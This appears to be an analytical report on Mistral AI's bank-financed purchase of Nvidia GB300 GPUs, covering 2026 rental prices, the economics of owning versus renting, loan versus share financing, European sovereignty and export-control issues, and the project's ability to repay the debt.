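The November price was already well below the peak. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that an index based on actual transactions had fallen 24% since mid-October, which implies a peak of about $14.30. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centers, had also cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Small customers now paid about as much as large ones such as Anthropic and Google.

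The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* attributed the change to a "sudden overhang of supply". 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. SemiAnalysis saw this as a sign of extra supply rather than weak demand. It pointed to new capacity from Nvidia's partners and SpaceX, and to about 300 megawatts that had lost its foreign tenants because of new American export rules.

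Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without a very fast network, but still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. Mistral's 13,800 GPUs would belong to the second group. Musk has an interest in high rents for large clusters, but at the time he also had an interest in low ones, because SpaceX was trying to rent GB300s from others.

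Prices for multi-year GB300 contracts are harder to find because providers and customers negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis lists a "retail" rate of $5.00 per hour, less than half the November market price, but the figure is undated and may come from before the autumn peak. Data Gravity also wrote that customers who commit pay well below list prices. For a long contract, $5.00 is therefore a cautious estimate, and the true price in late 2026 was probably higher.

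### When owning is cheaper

A customer who rents on demand pays only for the hours it uses, while an owner pays for all of them. Owning is therefore cheaper only above a certain level of use:

break-even utilization = cost of owning per hour of the year ÷ rental price

At the November price, this is $3.17 ÷ $10.85, or 29%. Mistral would need to keep the GPUs busy for only seven hours a day. The result depends heavily on the rental price and on how long the chips stay useful:

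| Useful life | Cost of owning, per hour of the year | Rent of $3 | $4 | $5 | $7.10 | $10.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.27 | Never | Never | 85% | 60% | 39% |
| 4 years | $3.58 | Never | 90% | 72% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 years | $3.17 | Never | 79% | 63% | 45% | 29% |
| 6 years | $2.89 | 96% | 72% | 58% | 41% | 27% |

"Never" means renting is cheaper even if the owner uses the chips every hour. Renting is cheaper at $3 unless the chips last six years and are almost always in use. It is also cheaper at $4 if they last only three years. At $7.10, the lowest list price in October, owning is cheaper in every row for a company that uses its GPUs most of the time.

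Mistral can probably keep its chips busy more easily than a company that only answers users' requests, because it can train its own models at night, when requests tend to drop. But that training may not earn enough to repay the banks.

Under a long take-or-pay contract, Mistral would pay for rented chips whether or not it used them, so utilization doesn't affect the choice between renting and owning. Owning is cheaper if the contract price is above $3.17 per chip-hour. At $5.00, it would save $1.83 per chip-hour, or about $221 million a year for the whole cluster.

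This advantage shrinks if rents keep falling, because a customer on short contracts can take the lower price each year and an owner can't. A customer who pays $5.00 in the first year and 30% less each year after that would pay an average of $2.95 over five years, with later payments discounted at 10% a year. Renting would then be cheaper even if Mistral used its own GPUs around the clock. If rents started at $10.85 and fell just as fast, the average would be $6.41, and owning would be cheaper above 49% utilization.

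Mistral also decided to buy before rents reached the high levels of late 2026. In early 2026, when it was presumably negotiating with the banks, Blackwell GPUs rented for $2.75 per hour. In November the B300 cost about 14% more than the older B200, according to EconoTimes, and the same premium would put an early 2026 B300 at roughly $3.14 per hour, almost exactly the cost of owning one.

Mistral may have paid less for its hardware than the example assumes. Its first GB300s arrived in December, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that server makers raised their prices sharply from January. At $65,000 per GPU, owning would have cost $2.72 per hour, and Mistral would still have needed to use the GPUs 87% of the time to break even.

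Most market observers at the time also expected rents to fall steeply as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. So price alone was a weak reason for Mistral to buy. The purchase looks very good at the rents of late 2026, but much of that is due to a rise that few people had predicted.

### Access when chips are scarce

Mistral might not have been able to rent 13,800 GB300s at any reasonable price in March 2026, though the break-even calculation assumes it could have. SemiAnalysis wrote that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Half the providers it asked didn't have even 64 older GPUs to rent.

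Customers also had to commit for longer. Tunguz reported that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported price data from the start-up Silicon Data showing that long contracts weren't always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies paid extra to be sure of getting hardware later.

SemiAnalysis found that AI laboratories in the long-term rental market were signing four- or five-year contracts and increasingly paying more than 20% in advance. At $4 per GPU per hour, close to the spring price, a five-year contract for 13,800 GPUs would cost about $2.4 billion, and a 20% advance would be $484 million. In the example above, Mistral contributes $274 million of its own money to the purchase. Renting in a shortage could therefore have required more cash at the start than buying did, with fixed payments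 for about as long as the loan is likely to run.

This weakens the idea that Mistral gave up flexibility by borrowing. The flexible option was to rent a large cluster on a short contract, and that hardly existed in the spring of 2026. It had returned by December, when buyers could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, according to 凤凰网. A company making the same choice then would have had a much stronger case for renting.

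### Spare hours and newer chips

An owner can rent out GPUs it doesn't need. Suppose Mistral uses 60% of the hours itself, at a cost of $5.28 per used hour. If it sells another 20% to customers at $4 an hour, the cost of its own hours falls to $3.95 each. Mistral built Mistral Compute for such sales. It has since sold computing time under multi-year contracts, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that those contracts are for future data centers.

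Companies that rent chips can sometimes resell capacity too. During the spring shortage, SemiAnalysis heard of tenants subletting parts of their rented clusters. But a tenant needs a contract that allows this, and its landlord may be competing for the same customers. Mistral would also probably find spare hours hardest to sell when it had the most of them, since weak demand would affect other providers too.

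Owners are worse off than renters when better chips arrive. Renters can easily leave when a lease ends, as Anthropic did when it decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which are older than Blackwell. SpaceX had to look for new renters and offered the chips at about $5 per hour, about 23% below the market price, SpaceX资讯 reported. If Mistral had rented its GB300s for a year or two, it could similarly have moved to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. As an owner, it has to find another use for the old chips, sell them, or keep running them next to more efficient ones.

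Keeping the GPUs running would often make sense. In the example, they cost about $0.95 per hour to run, so an owner loses less by running them than by switching them off as long as the computing time is worth more than that. But if it is worth between $0.95 and $3.17 per hour, the GPUs would not earn back what Mistral paid for them.

Older chips have sometimes held their value surprisingly well. SemiAnalysis found customers in early 2026 renewing contracts for H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at the prices they had agreed two or three years earlier. One-year contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Owners who bought early benefited, while renters whose contracts ended had to pay more or leave. Owners can't count on such a shortage lasting five years, and the events of November suggest this one was easing.

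### Mistral's own reasons

Mistral's leaders have said little about cost. At the AI Now Summit in May 2026, Mensch said that to bring AI into companies "you actually need, as an AI provider, to own the full stack" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2026), meaning everything from the chips to the software that customers use.

Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, gave more practical reasons at the same event. Computing power had become scarcer, and Mistral was building data centers to secure it "not only for ourselves but also for our customers". Owning the hardware also gave Mistral early access to the newest equipment. Lacroix described staff repairing computers and fiber connections at Bruyères-le-Châtel to make training as fast as possible. A cloud provider's customers could rarely make such repairs themselves.

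According to VentureBeat, Lacroix added that the site had been training models since early 2026, so at least some GPUs must have been working there by around the time of the loan. They could have been GB200s or the first GB300s.

Mistral AI gave a similar reason for its smaller site at Les Ulis, where it expects "direct control over capacity" to reduce risks in the computing supply chain. When Mistral announced the loan, Mensch instead stressed that governments and companies wanted their own customized AI and that Mistral was building its infrastructure in Europe, Laurent reported. In August 2026, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* argued that customers, too, should control the computing capacity they need.

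TNW inferred that owning chips would appeal to European customers who want to avoid American cloud companies, but acknowledged that it ties up more capital. VentureBeat described ownership as both protection against shortages and a central part of Mistral's pitch to security-conscious customers. Both interpretations are plausible given Mistral's talk of control and autonomy, but neither outlet had access to the calculations behind the purchase.

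The shortage is the best supported of Mistral's reasons. SemiAnalysis and Tunguz documented it independently, and Mistral was already complaining about scarce GPUs when it launched Mistral Compute in 2025. Mensch's claim that an AI company must own its full stack is much weaker, because Anthropic sells AI to companies on a far larger scale and rents many of its chips, as its dealings with SpaceX show.

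None of these statements explains why Mistral borrowed the money instead of selling shares.

### What selling shares would have cost

Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025. If it had raised €722 million in new shares six months later, and investors had accepted €11.7 billion as its value before the new money, they would have received:

€722 million ÷ (€11,700 million + €722 million) ≈ 5.8%

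A founder with 10% of the company, for example, would have kept about 9.4%. Because Mistral had grown quickly in those six months, investors might well have accepted a higher valuation and a smaller stake.

At 8.5% over five years, with equal annual payments, the loan would instead cost Mistral about $223 million in total interest, or €194 million at the March 2026 exchange rate. This can't be compared directly with 5.8% of the company, because nobody knows what that stake will be worth.

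Interest of 8.5% a year turns €100 into about €150 after five years. If the value of Mistral's shares grows faster than that, its owners would give up more by selling 5.8% of the company than by paying interest. Mistral would have been worth €12.4 billion with the new money, so borrowing costs the owners less than selling shares if the company is worth more than about €18.7 billion after five years.

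Mistral seems to have roughly reached that level within six months. It sold €3 billion of shares at a valuation of more than €21 billion in September 2026, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026). So far, borrowing has been much cheaper for the existing owners than selling shares in March would have been, but this would change if the valuation fell again before the loan ends.

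### What a loan demands in return

In the 8.5% example, Mistral would owe the banks about $211 million a year, however well or badly its business did. That is more than half its annual recurring revenue at the time of the loan, although the payments are supposed to come mainly from the project.

Borrowing also makes Mistral's own investment riskier. Suppose the GPUs are busy 70% of the time and each GPU-hour is worth $5. The cluster then brings in $423 million a year and costs $114 million to run. If shareholders had paid for everything, the remaining $309 million would all be available to Mistral. With the loan, Mistral pays the banks $211 million of it and keeps $98 million.

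If the price then fell by 20%, to $4, a cluster without debt would produce $224 million, or 27% less. With the loan, Mistral would keep less than $14 million, or 86% less. The loan lets Mistral run a billion-dollar cluster while putting up perhaps a quarter of the money itself, but Mistral would bear nearly all of the loss from a price drop.

The limited recourse softens this, since Mistral's owners keep the gains if the GPUs do well and pass some of the worst losses to the banks.

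The banks probably also restrict what Mistral can do. Lenders to such projects usually limit cash withdrawals and stop the borrower from selling the equipment or taking on more debt without permission. If Mistral wanted to replace the GB300s early, it would probably have to repay the banks first.

Shareholders make demands too. New investors in young companies often ask for a seat on the board, a veto over some decisions, or the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company. Their influence can last as long as they own the shares, while the banks' restrictions end once Mistral has repaid the loan.

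### Why chips suit loans and research suits shares

A lender can earn only interest and fees, so it avoids risks that a shareholder would take. Suppose a company needs €100 million for research that has a 20% chance of producing something worth €1 billion and an 80% chance of producing nothing. On average the research yields €200 million, twice its cost, so an investor who owns the whole venture would find it attractive.

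A bank that lent the money at 9% would receive €109 million if the research succeeded and nothing if it failed. On average, it would get back less than €22 million. Raising the rate could not solve this, because the bank would have to charge at least 400% interest to break even.

Now suppose the company spends the €100 million on GPUs for a reliable customer. The GPUs have a 95% chance of earning €115 million after running costs, and a 5% chance that the customer fails and the lender recovers only €50 million. A bank charging 9% would get back €106 million on average, which is acceptable for a bank. The GPUs would return about €112 million on average, which would disappoint investors who hope for a company worth ten times as much.

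Lenders therefore look for predictable income and for something they can sell if the income stops. In an article on Nvidia's plans to attract long-term investors to AI data centers, SiliconANGLE said those investors would mainly examine customers' commitments, utilization, cash flow and the computers' residual value. SemiAnalysis found that a customer who commits for five years helps a GPU company borrow on favorable terms.

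Research has none of these features. Mistral cannot know beforehand how good a model will be, and a bank would gain little from seizing one that anyone can download.

A loan that ends while the GPUs still bring in revenue also suits them better than a share sale. New shareholders keep their claim on Mistral's profits indefinitely, but the GB300s may be of little use after five or six years. If Mistral had sold 5.8% of itself to buy them, its founders and earlier investors would still have been giving up that share long after the chips had been retired.

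These arguments apply fully only to GPUs that earn money from customers. When Mistral trains its own models at Bruyères-le-Châtel, it is borrowing to fund research, even though the banks hold the chips as collateral. If it reserved half the GPUs for training, about $105 million of the $211 million due each year would be for GPUs that bring in no direct income. Mistral would have to cover that from sales of its models or from its cash, much of which came from selling shares.

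## Does owning the chips make Mistral independent?

Mistral presents its data centers as a step towards European control over AI, and Linklaters used similar language about "domestically owned and operated" GPUs. The purchase gives Mistral more control, but the company still depends on American technology. Mensch acknowledged this under oath on 12 May 2026, telling a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence that Europe had to compete in AI but "évidemment" (obviously) could not do so without foreign suppliers, according to the official transcript, *Compte rendu n° 42* (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

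People usually call this control sovereignty. The term covers several things that are easier to check separately: where the data is, which country's laws apply to the operator, who can stop the service, who owns the hardware, and who supplies the next generation.

### Where the data is, and whose law applies

Buying GPUs did little to change where customers keep their data. They could already keep it in France, where American cloud companies have data centers. Mistral wrote in August 2026 that most of its customers run its models in their own data centers or cloud accounts. Those customers' data never needs to reach Bruyères-le-Châtel. Customers who use Mistral's computers can now choose between processing in Europe and in the United States, although Mistral may send limited data to subcontractors outside the chosen region.

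The operator's nationality matters more. Patrice Navarro, a partner at Clifford Chance, argues that customers used to ask mainly where their data was stored, but now also ask who controls the equipment and who can access it remotely.

European customers worry most about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when served with a legal order, wherever the data is stored. For the contents of files and messages, the order is normally a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. A provider can ask an American judge to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has also let US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each person.

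Microsoft, Google and Amazon remain subject to these laws even when they store data in Paris. A French operator can therefore offer protection from them that the American companies can't, and some customers want it. Mensch has said the idea for a French AI data center came from companies looking for a European provider alongside the American ones, according to PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership*.

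Mistral is probably much less exposed to the US CLOUD Act than Microsoft is, but its exposure isn't zero. The act can apply to a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States, and Mistral sells to American customers and offers processing there. An American court would have to decide whether that business gave it power over data in France. *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* (Patience, 2026) therefore overstates the advantage when it credits Mistral with "no CLOUD Act exposure".

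Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the inquiry that a sovereign cloud must be free of foreign control and that its data must never come under American jurisdiction. As far as outsiders can tell, Mistral meets the first condition, but it can't fully guarantee the second while it does business in the United States.

### Who could stop the service

Renting from American cloud companies exposed Mistral to the US government as well as to the market, because US sanctions can bar American companies from serving a particular person or organization. Mensch told the inquiry that users of AI in essential services, especially defense, must be sure that nobody can cut off their access.

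Owning the GPUs protects Mistral because no American cloud company can take them back. Eclairion, which owns the site, could still interrupt Mistral's use of them, as could the electricity network or, after a default, the banks.

Nvidia could not easily shut down the chips either. It said in August 2025 that they contain no kill switch. If the US government barred Nvidia from dealing with Mistral, the installed GPUs would keep working, but Mistral would lose repairs, spare parts and security updates. If 5% of the remaining GPUs then failed each year, a hypothetical rate, Mistral would still have about 10,700 of its 13,800 after five years. By contrast, a customer whose American cloud provider had to close its account could lose access to everything there in a day.

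American export policy would still affect Mistral in other ways. US export rules continue to apply to advanced American chips after they leave the country, so Mistral might need a license to resell them to some buyers. Having fewer permitted buyers could also lower the price the banks get in a forced sale. Clifford Chance now advises lenders to check export controls before they finance computing equipment.

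US chip export policy has favored France so far. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries' purchases of advanced AI chips but exempted France and 17 other allies or partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Neither decision hurt Mistral, but France had no vote in either.

### Nvidia's several roles

The most common criticism of Mistral's sovereignty argument is that the chips are American. aivancity's *A strategic alliance at the heart of digital sovereignty* called it "sovereignty with conditions" for this reason. GlobalData analyst Steven Schuchart said of Nvidia that "nobody can touch them right now" in a Verdict (2025) article about the company's efforts to present itself as Europe's partner in AI sovereignty.

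Lacroix doesn't dispute this. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," he said of advanced American chips at a conference on 8 June 2026 (Gerut 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He said Mistral would help European alternatives if they appeared, but for now was "getting control where we can".

Mistral also depends on Nvidia's software. Developers usually program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a set of Nvidia tools that works only with the company's own chips. To switch to another manufacturer, Mistral would have to rewrite and retest some of the code that trains and runs its models, and that code might run more slowly until engineers had tuned it for the new chips. Owning the GPUs doesn't reduce the work of switching, which may grow each year that Mistral keeps developing code for them.

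Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral. It was one of the existing investors that bought more shares in September 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Clifford Chance describes Nvidia's investments in companies that buy its chips as a form of "circular economy". The size of the stake isn't public, and nothing suggests that it gives Nvidia control. Nvidia's interests are mixed, though, because it gains as a shareholder if Mistral becomes more profitable, but as a supplier if Mistral pays high prices and never switches to another company's chips.

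Foreign ownership as a whole may matter more than Nvidia's stake. The 2022 rules for SecNumCloud, the French security agency's qualification for cloud providers, limit shareholders from outside the European Union to 24% each and 39% together. In May, American venture capital funds held less than 30% of Mistral, according to Mensch. The September investors, who included Samsung and BlackRock as well as Europeans, then received about 14% of the company. Mistral could therefore be near the 39% limit, though it hasn't published enough to tell. If Mistral wants this qualification for its own cloud, borrowing has an advantage over selling shares to foreign investors, because a loan doesn't add to foreign ownership.

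### Mistral's reply to its critics

Mensch's main answer is that sovereignty should mean leverage rather than isolation. He told the inquiry that making and exporting some digital services would give Europe something to bargain with, which it lacks if it imports them all. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) takes a similar view. It says that the most critical component is still American, but that importing chips is considerably different from also having to rent nearly all computing from foreign companies.

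Europe has more leverage than Mistral does, because every leading chipmaker needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Mistral has little leverage over Nvidia, because an order worth about a billion dollars is small for Nvidia and other customers would have bought the GPUs during the shortage.

Mensch also makes an economic argument about who gets the profit. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $10 billion a year and can bring in $20 billion, leaving a gross margin of 50% to spend on research. In the previous section's example, the GPUs' loss of value makes up half the yearly cost of owning them. On those figures, about $25 of every $100 in revenue would pay for hardware, mostly from Nvidia and its suppliers, and $50 would be left for Mistral. If Mistral rented the GPUs from an American cloud company, that company would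 take part of the $50.

Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of parliament for the left-wing party La France insoumise, raised a different objection at the hearing. He asked how a huge data center campus planned at Fouju, southeast of Paris, could serve French sovereignty when Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX was paying for much of it and Nvidia was a partner. Mensch replied that Mistral had only a very small stake in the campus and that no European investor could supply that much money. He considered foreign money acceptable if control and governance were sound. Saint-Martin's objection doesn't apply to Bruyères-le-Châtel, where the money is a loan and most of the lenders are French.

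The inquiry remained concerned about France as a whole, and its report of 8 July 2026 described the country as "vassalisée", or reduced to a vassal, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026). Mensch had used a similar image in May, but as a warning of what would happen if Europe failed to build its own AI services.

### Would a chip of its own help?

On 28 May 2026, Mensch told the broadcaster CNBC that Mistral was exploring the design of its own chips. Custom chips could "lower the cost of deploying tokens to meaningful extents", he said, according to the excerpt in climateerinvest's *A.I. "Mistral to explore designing own chips, CEO says"* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Mensch thought owning the chip design "should come at some point", but said Mistral relied on Nvidia for now and was only "testing a few things here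 and there". NDTV overstated this as a plan to design chips.

A chip built only for language models could save money because it can leave out the circuits a GPU needs for other kinds of program and use less electricity per token. Its owner would also avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but would still have to pay a manufacturer.

But designing a chip costs roughly the same however many Mistral makes. Suppose the design costs $500 million, which is also an invented figure. Spread over 13,800 chips, that would add about $36,000 to each and probably cancel out any saving. Mistral hopes to reach one gigawatt around 2030, and Mensch says a GPU uses about two kilowatts. One gigawatt would therefore power 500,000 chips, and the design would add only $1,000 to each.

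This may explain why Lacroix sounded more cautious than Mensch. Gerut reported that eleven days after the CNBC interview, Lacroix said it was a bit too early for Mistral to think about designing a chip, but that Mistral would probably use a good one from somebody else.

Samsung could become a partner, since it makes memory as well as processors that other companies design. Mensch visited its Hwaseong campus in April 2026 to discuss chip supplies, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026). But the partnership Samsung (2026) announced in September is about using Mistral's AI in Samsung's chip business. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*, wrote that Mistral could also buy Samsung's chips, which would not require Mistral to design its own.

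Most recently, in December 2026, Mistral and seven other companies, including ASML, Nokia and Siemens, presented in Paris projects for chips, computing and industrial AI, but still had to find some of the funding, according to Libnanews' *IA industrielle* (2026). This suggests that Mistral's interest has lasted, but a joint project that still needs money is far from putting a Mistral chip in a data center.

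Even a successful chip design would leave Mistral dependent on foreign factories. Nvidia itself outsources its manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. An AI chip also needs very fast memory, which comes mostly from South Korean and American companies. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Journal du Net's *Avec le projet Tessalia, Thalès peut-il combler l'angle mort de l'industrie* (2026) called this step a blind spot of European industry, and the French plant it described has a Taiwanese partner, Foxconn.

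Public programs are unlikely to change this soon. Europe makes about 10% of the world's semiconductors, down from 40% thirty years ago, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Semi-conducteurs* (2026). Its share of the chip design market is below 1%, according to Golberg's *L'UE débloque 525 millions d'euros pour faire émerger des champions européens* (2026). The EU platform Golberg described has €525 million for all of Europe, less than Mistral borrowed for one group of GPUs, and gives a start-up at most €16 million. France presented its own chip strategy on 1 December 2026, but a factory in Taiwan still makes its flagship processor, according to Lausson's *La France a un plan pour s'imposer dans les puces pour IA* (2026).

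A custom chip might not escape American export policy either. US rules can cover chips made abroad using American software or machines, and nearly all advanced chips are made this way. Mistral would get a cheaper chip and more bargaining power with Nvidia, but it would replace some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on a manufacturer in Taiwan or South Korea.

### What the purchase changes

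Some of the control that Mistral gained comes from owning the GPUs, and some simply from using a European operator. Renting from a European cloud company such as Scaleway or OVHcloud would have provided the second part without a loan:

| | Renting from an American cloud | Renting from a European cloud | Owning the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | France, if the customer wants | France, if the customer wants | France, if the customer wants |
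| Law that applies to the operator | French, EU and American | Mainly French and EU | Mainly French and EU |
| Who can withdraw the GPUs | The cloud company, or the US government through it | The cloud company | The banks, after a default |
| Owner of the GPUs | An American company | A European company | Mistral, with the banks probably holding a claim |
| Source of the next generation | Nvidia, other American chipmakers or the cloud company's own designs | Most likely Nvidia | Most likely Nvidia |

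Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, so leaving the American clouds may make Mistral more dependent on Nvidia. Owning the GB300s gives Mistral secure access to them, but only for as long as they are worth running. When Mistral replaces them, it will again need a foreign supplier to sell it chips and, almost certainly, the American government to allow the sale.

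## Who will use the chips, and what if income falls short?

The seven banks need somebody to pay for time on the GPUs. The possible payers are outside customers, who can train models or use finished ones there, and Mistral itself. Mistral would have to pay for its own training with income from its other products or with its shareholders' money.

### Mistral as the main user

Mistral probably uses most of the GPUs itself. In May 2026 w.media described Bruyères-le-Châtel as a site for training and the new 10-megawatt facility at Les Ulis as a site for inference. This fits Lacroix's account of the training at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral has not published how it divides GPU hours between itself and its customers.

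Mistral is also the user most likely to commit for as long as the loan runs. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, found that AI laboratories will sign contracts of three years or more, while companies that mainly run finished models for others refuse to commit for more than one year. If Mistral's outside customers behave the same way, the project will have to renew or replace their contracts several times before it has repaid the banks.

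In August 2026 Mistral introduced a paid tier with guaranteed service levels and began offering other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. If customers come to prefer a competitor's open model, Mistral can still earn money by running it on its GPUs.

### Is Nvidia a paying user?

It is unclear whether Nvidia pays for anything at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The only hint that it does is Gide's statement that the data center "will notably be made available to Nvidia", which may just mean that it will contain Nvidia's chips.

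One possible explanation is DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace through which Nvidia gives start-ups and developers access to other companies' GPUs. Nvidia wrote that Mistral planned to take part. In that case, Mistral would supply GPUs through Nvidia, but the developers would be the real customers.

Another is a backstop, in which Nvidia promises to rent a cloud company's GPUs at an agreed minimum price if other customers don't, and takes a share of the income above that minimum. In an example by Nishball and colleagues, a cloud company charges $6.75 per GPU-hour against a minimum of $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the cloud company keeps $5.52. The cloud company gives up this income because lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating.

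Nishball and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that lenders still required a contract or guarantee from a large cloud company with a strong credit rating, and had almost no interest in lending without one. Nobody has named such a company in Mistral's case. Undisclosed backing of this kind would explain why the lenders agreed to the loan.

But the timing makes an Nvidia backstop less likely. Every backstop that Nvidia had announced by July was in the Asia-Pacific region, and the first dated from June, more than two months after Mistral's loan. Nvidia had other backstops that were not yet public, so one for Mistral is possible. A long-term commitment by Mistral itself is still the simpler explanation, and the calculations below assume that Nvidia pays nothing.

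### Microsoft's agreement

Microsoft is Mistral Compute's biggest announced customer. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) described a "multibillion dollar commitment" by Microsoft to use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity for AI development and Microsoft's cloud services. Dastin reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud would be able to use Mistral's data centers in France. Mensch declined to give specifics.

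This contract probably doesn't cover the chips that the seven banks financed, although a contract like it would be excellent support for a loan, much as Meta's contracts were for CoreWeave. The joint statement refers to thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's next generation, and names no site. La Clé Publique also treats them as separate from the 13,800 GB300s. The companies announced the agreement almost four months after the loan, so the banks could have counted on it only if negotiations were already far advanced.

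Some of Microsoft's GPUs could still end up at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral has reserved capacity on a campus at Fouju, but that campus won't open until early 2028. Eclairion expects another 60 megawatts by 2027 and had half its platforms still available. But Microsoft would be paying for different machines from those bought with the loan. The banks would have a claim on Microsoft's payments only if the company that borrowed from them also owned the new GPUs.

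The agreement does help them indirectly, because Mistral is more likely to keep paying for its own use of the GB300s if it has billions of dollars in orders from Microsoft.

### European Compute Units

On 11 August 2026, Mistral introduced European Compute Units, a way for companies to reserve computing time years in advance. A buyer commits to a certain amount and can later spend it on any of the services that Mistral Compute offers. The first five buyers, according to Stanciuc, were:

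- ASML
- Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology company
- Capgemini, a French IT services company
- Caisse des Dépôts
- CMA CGM, a French shipping group

They reportedly committed for around five years with no right to leave early. Lacroix gave these terms to European Business Magazine, and Stanciuc repeated them, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. Mistral did not publish the amounts.

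The buyers' five-year contracts, which have no early exit, are almost exactly what a lender wants, but they are mainly for data centers that Mistral has yet to build. Mistral wrote that the buyers' combined demand would help determine what capacity it builds and where, which makes little sense for a cluster it had already bought. It didn't say whether the buyers would get time at Bruyères-le-Châtel until new sites open, so their money can't be counted as income for this loan.

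### Orders from shareholders

ASML, a Mistral customer, is also a shareholder and led the company's 2025 share sale. Stanciuc argued that an order from an investor is weaker evidence about the wider market than an order from a company with no stake in Mistral.

An investor can profit from placing an order with a company it partly owns, even if it has little use for the computing time, because the order can raise the value of its shares. Suppose it owns 10% of a company that other investors value at 20 times its annual revenue. An order worth €10 million a year would raise the value of the company by €200 million and the value of the investor's stake by €20 million, at least on paper.

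Money can also circulate between a company and its investors, when the company uses their investment to buy from them or when they buy from it as customers. The European Central Bank, which supervises most of Mistral's lenders, warned in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

There is no sign that ASML ordered more than it needs, and it already used Mistral's models. Microsoft and Nvidia also hold shares in Mistral, so the same caution applies to Microsoft's order. Caisse des Dépôts's position is even more complicated because it is a customer, a part-owner of two of the lenders and, through Bpifrance, an indirect shareholder.

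The objection matters less to a lender while the contract lasts, because ASML has to pay whatever its motives were. Once the contract ends, though, Mistral needs customers who just want the computing time.

### Revenue is not cash for the banks

According to press reports early in the year, Mistral was aiming for annual recurring revenue of about €1 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching that from February's $400 million would require growth of about 11% a month. In September, Mistral said it had more than 125 large companies as customers but gave no revenue figure, so it is unclear how close it was to the target.

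These figures don't show whether Mistral can repay the loan. Annual recurring revenue is calculated as if every customer will stay, and it leaves out all costs, including salaries, research and rented computers.

Much of Mistral's revenue comes from customers who run its models elsewhere, and under a limited-recourse loan the banks normally have no claim on that revenue.

Some of the project's income could come from Mistral itself. If the GPUs are in use 80% of the time at $4 per hour and Mistral takes half of those hours, it would owe the project about $193 million a year, nearly half its February revenue figure. The project would record this as income, so it could look healthy without any new customers. In the group's accounts, the payment would cancel out because one part of Mistral had paid another.

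### Cutting the rental price until the loan fails

This example tests how far the hourly price of using the chips could fall before the project's income no longer covered its loan payments. It assumes the same five-year loan at 8.5%, with annual payments of $211 million and running costs of $114 million. It also assumes that customers or Mistral itself pay for 80% of the available hours.

Nishball and colleagues put the price of a GB300 in July 2026 at $6.75 per hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. At $4.00, the debt service coverage ratio works out as follows:

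13,800 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 80% × $4.00 ≈ $387 million

($387 million − $114 million) ÷ $211 million ≈ 1.29

That is almost exactly the 1.3 that Nishball and colleagues say lenders want. They also found that lenders usually provide 70% to 80% of the hardware's value, which fits the 75% assumed earlier for Mistral.

The ratio changes quickly when the price or the use of the GPUs changes:

| Price per GPU-hour | 60% in use | 70% in use | 80% in use |
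|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | 1.78 | 2.17 | 2.56 |
| $5.00 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 1.75 |
| $4.00 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| $3.50 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| $3.00 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

At 80% use, the ratio drops below 1 if the price falls below $3.36, only 16% less than $4.00. At $4.00, it drops below 1 if customers pay for less than 67% of the hours.

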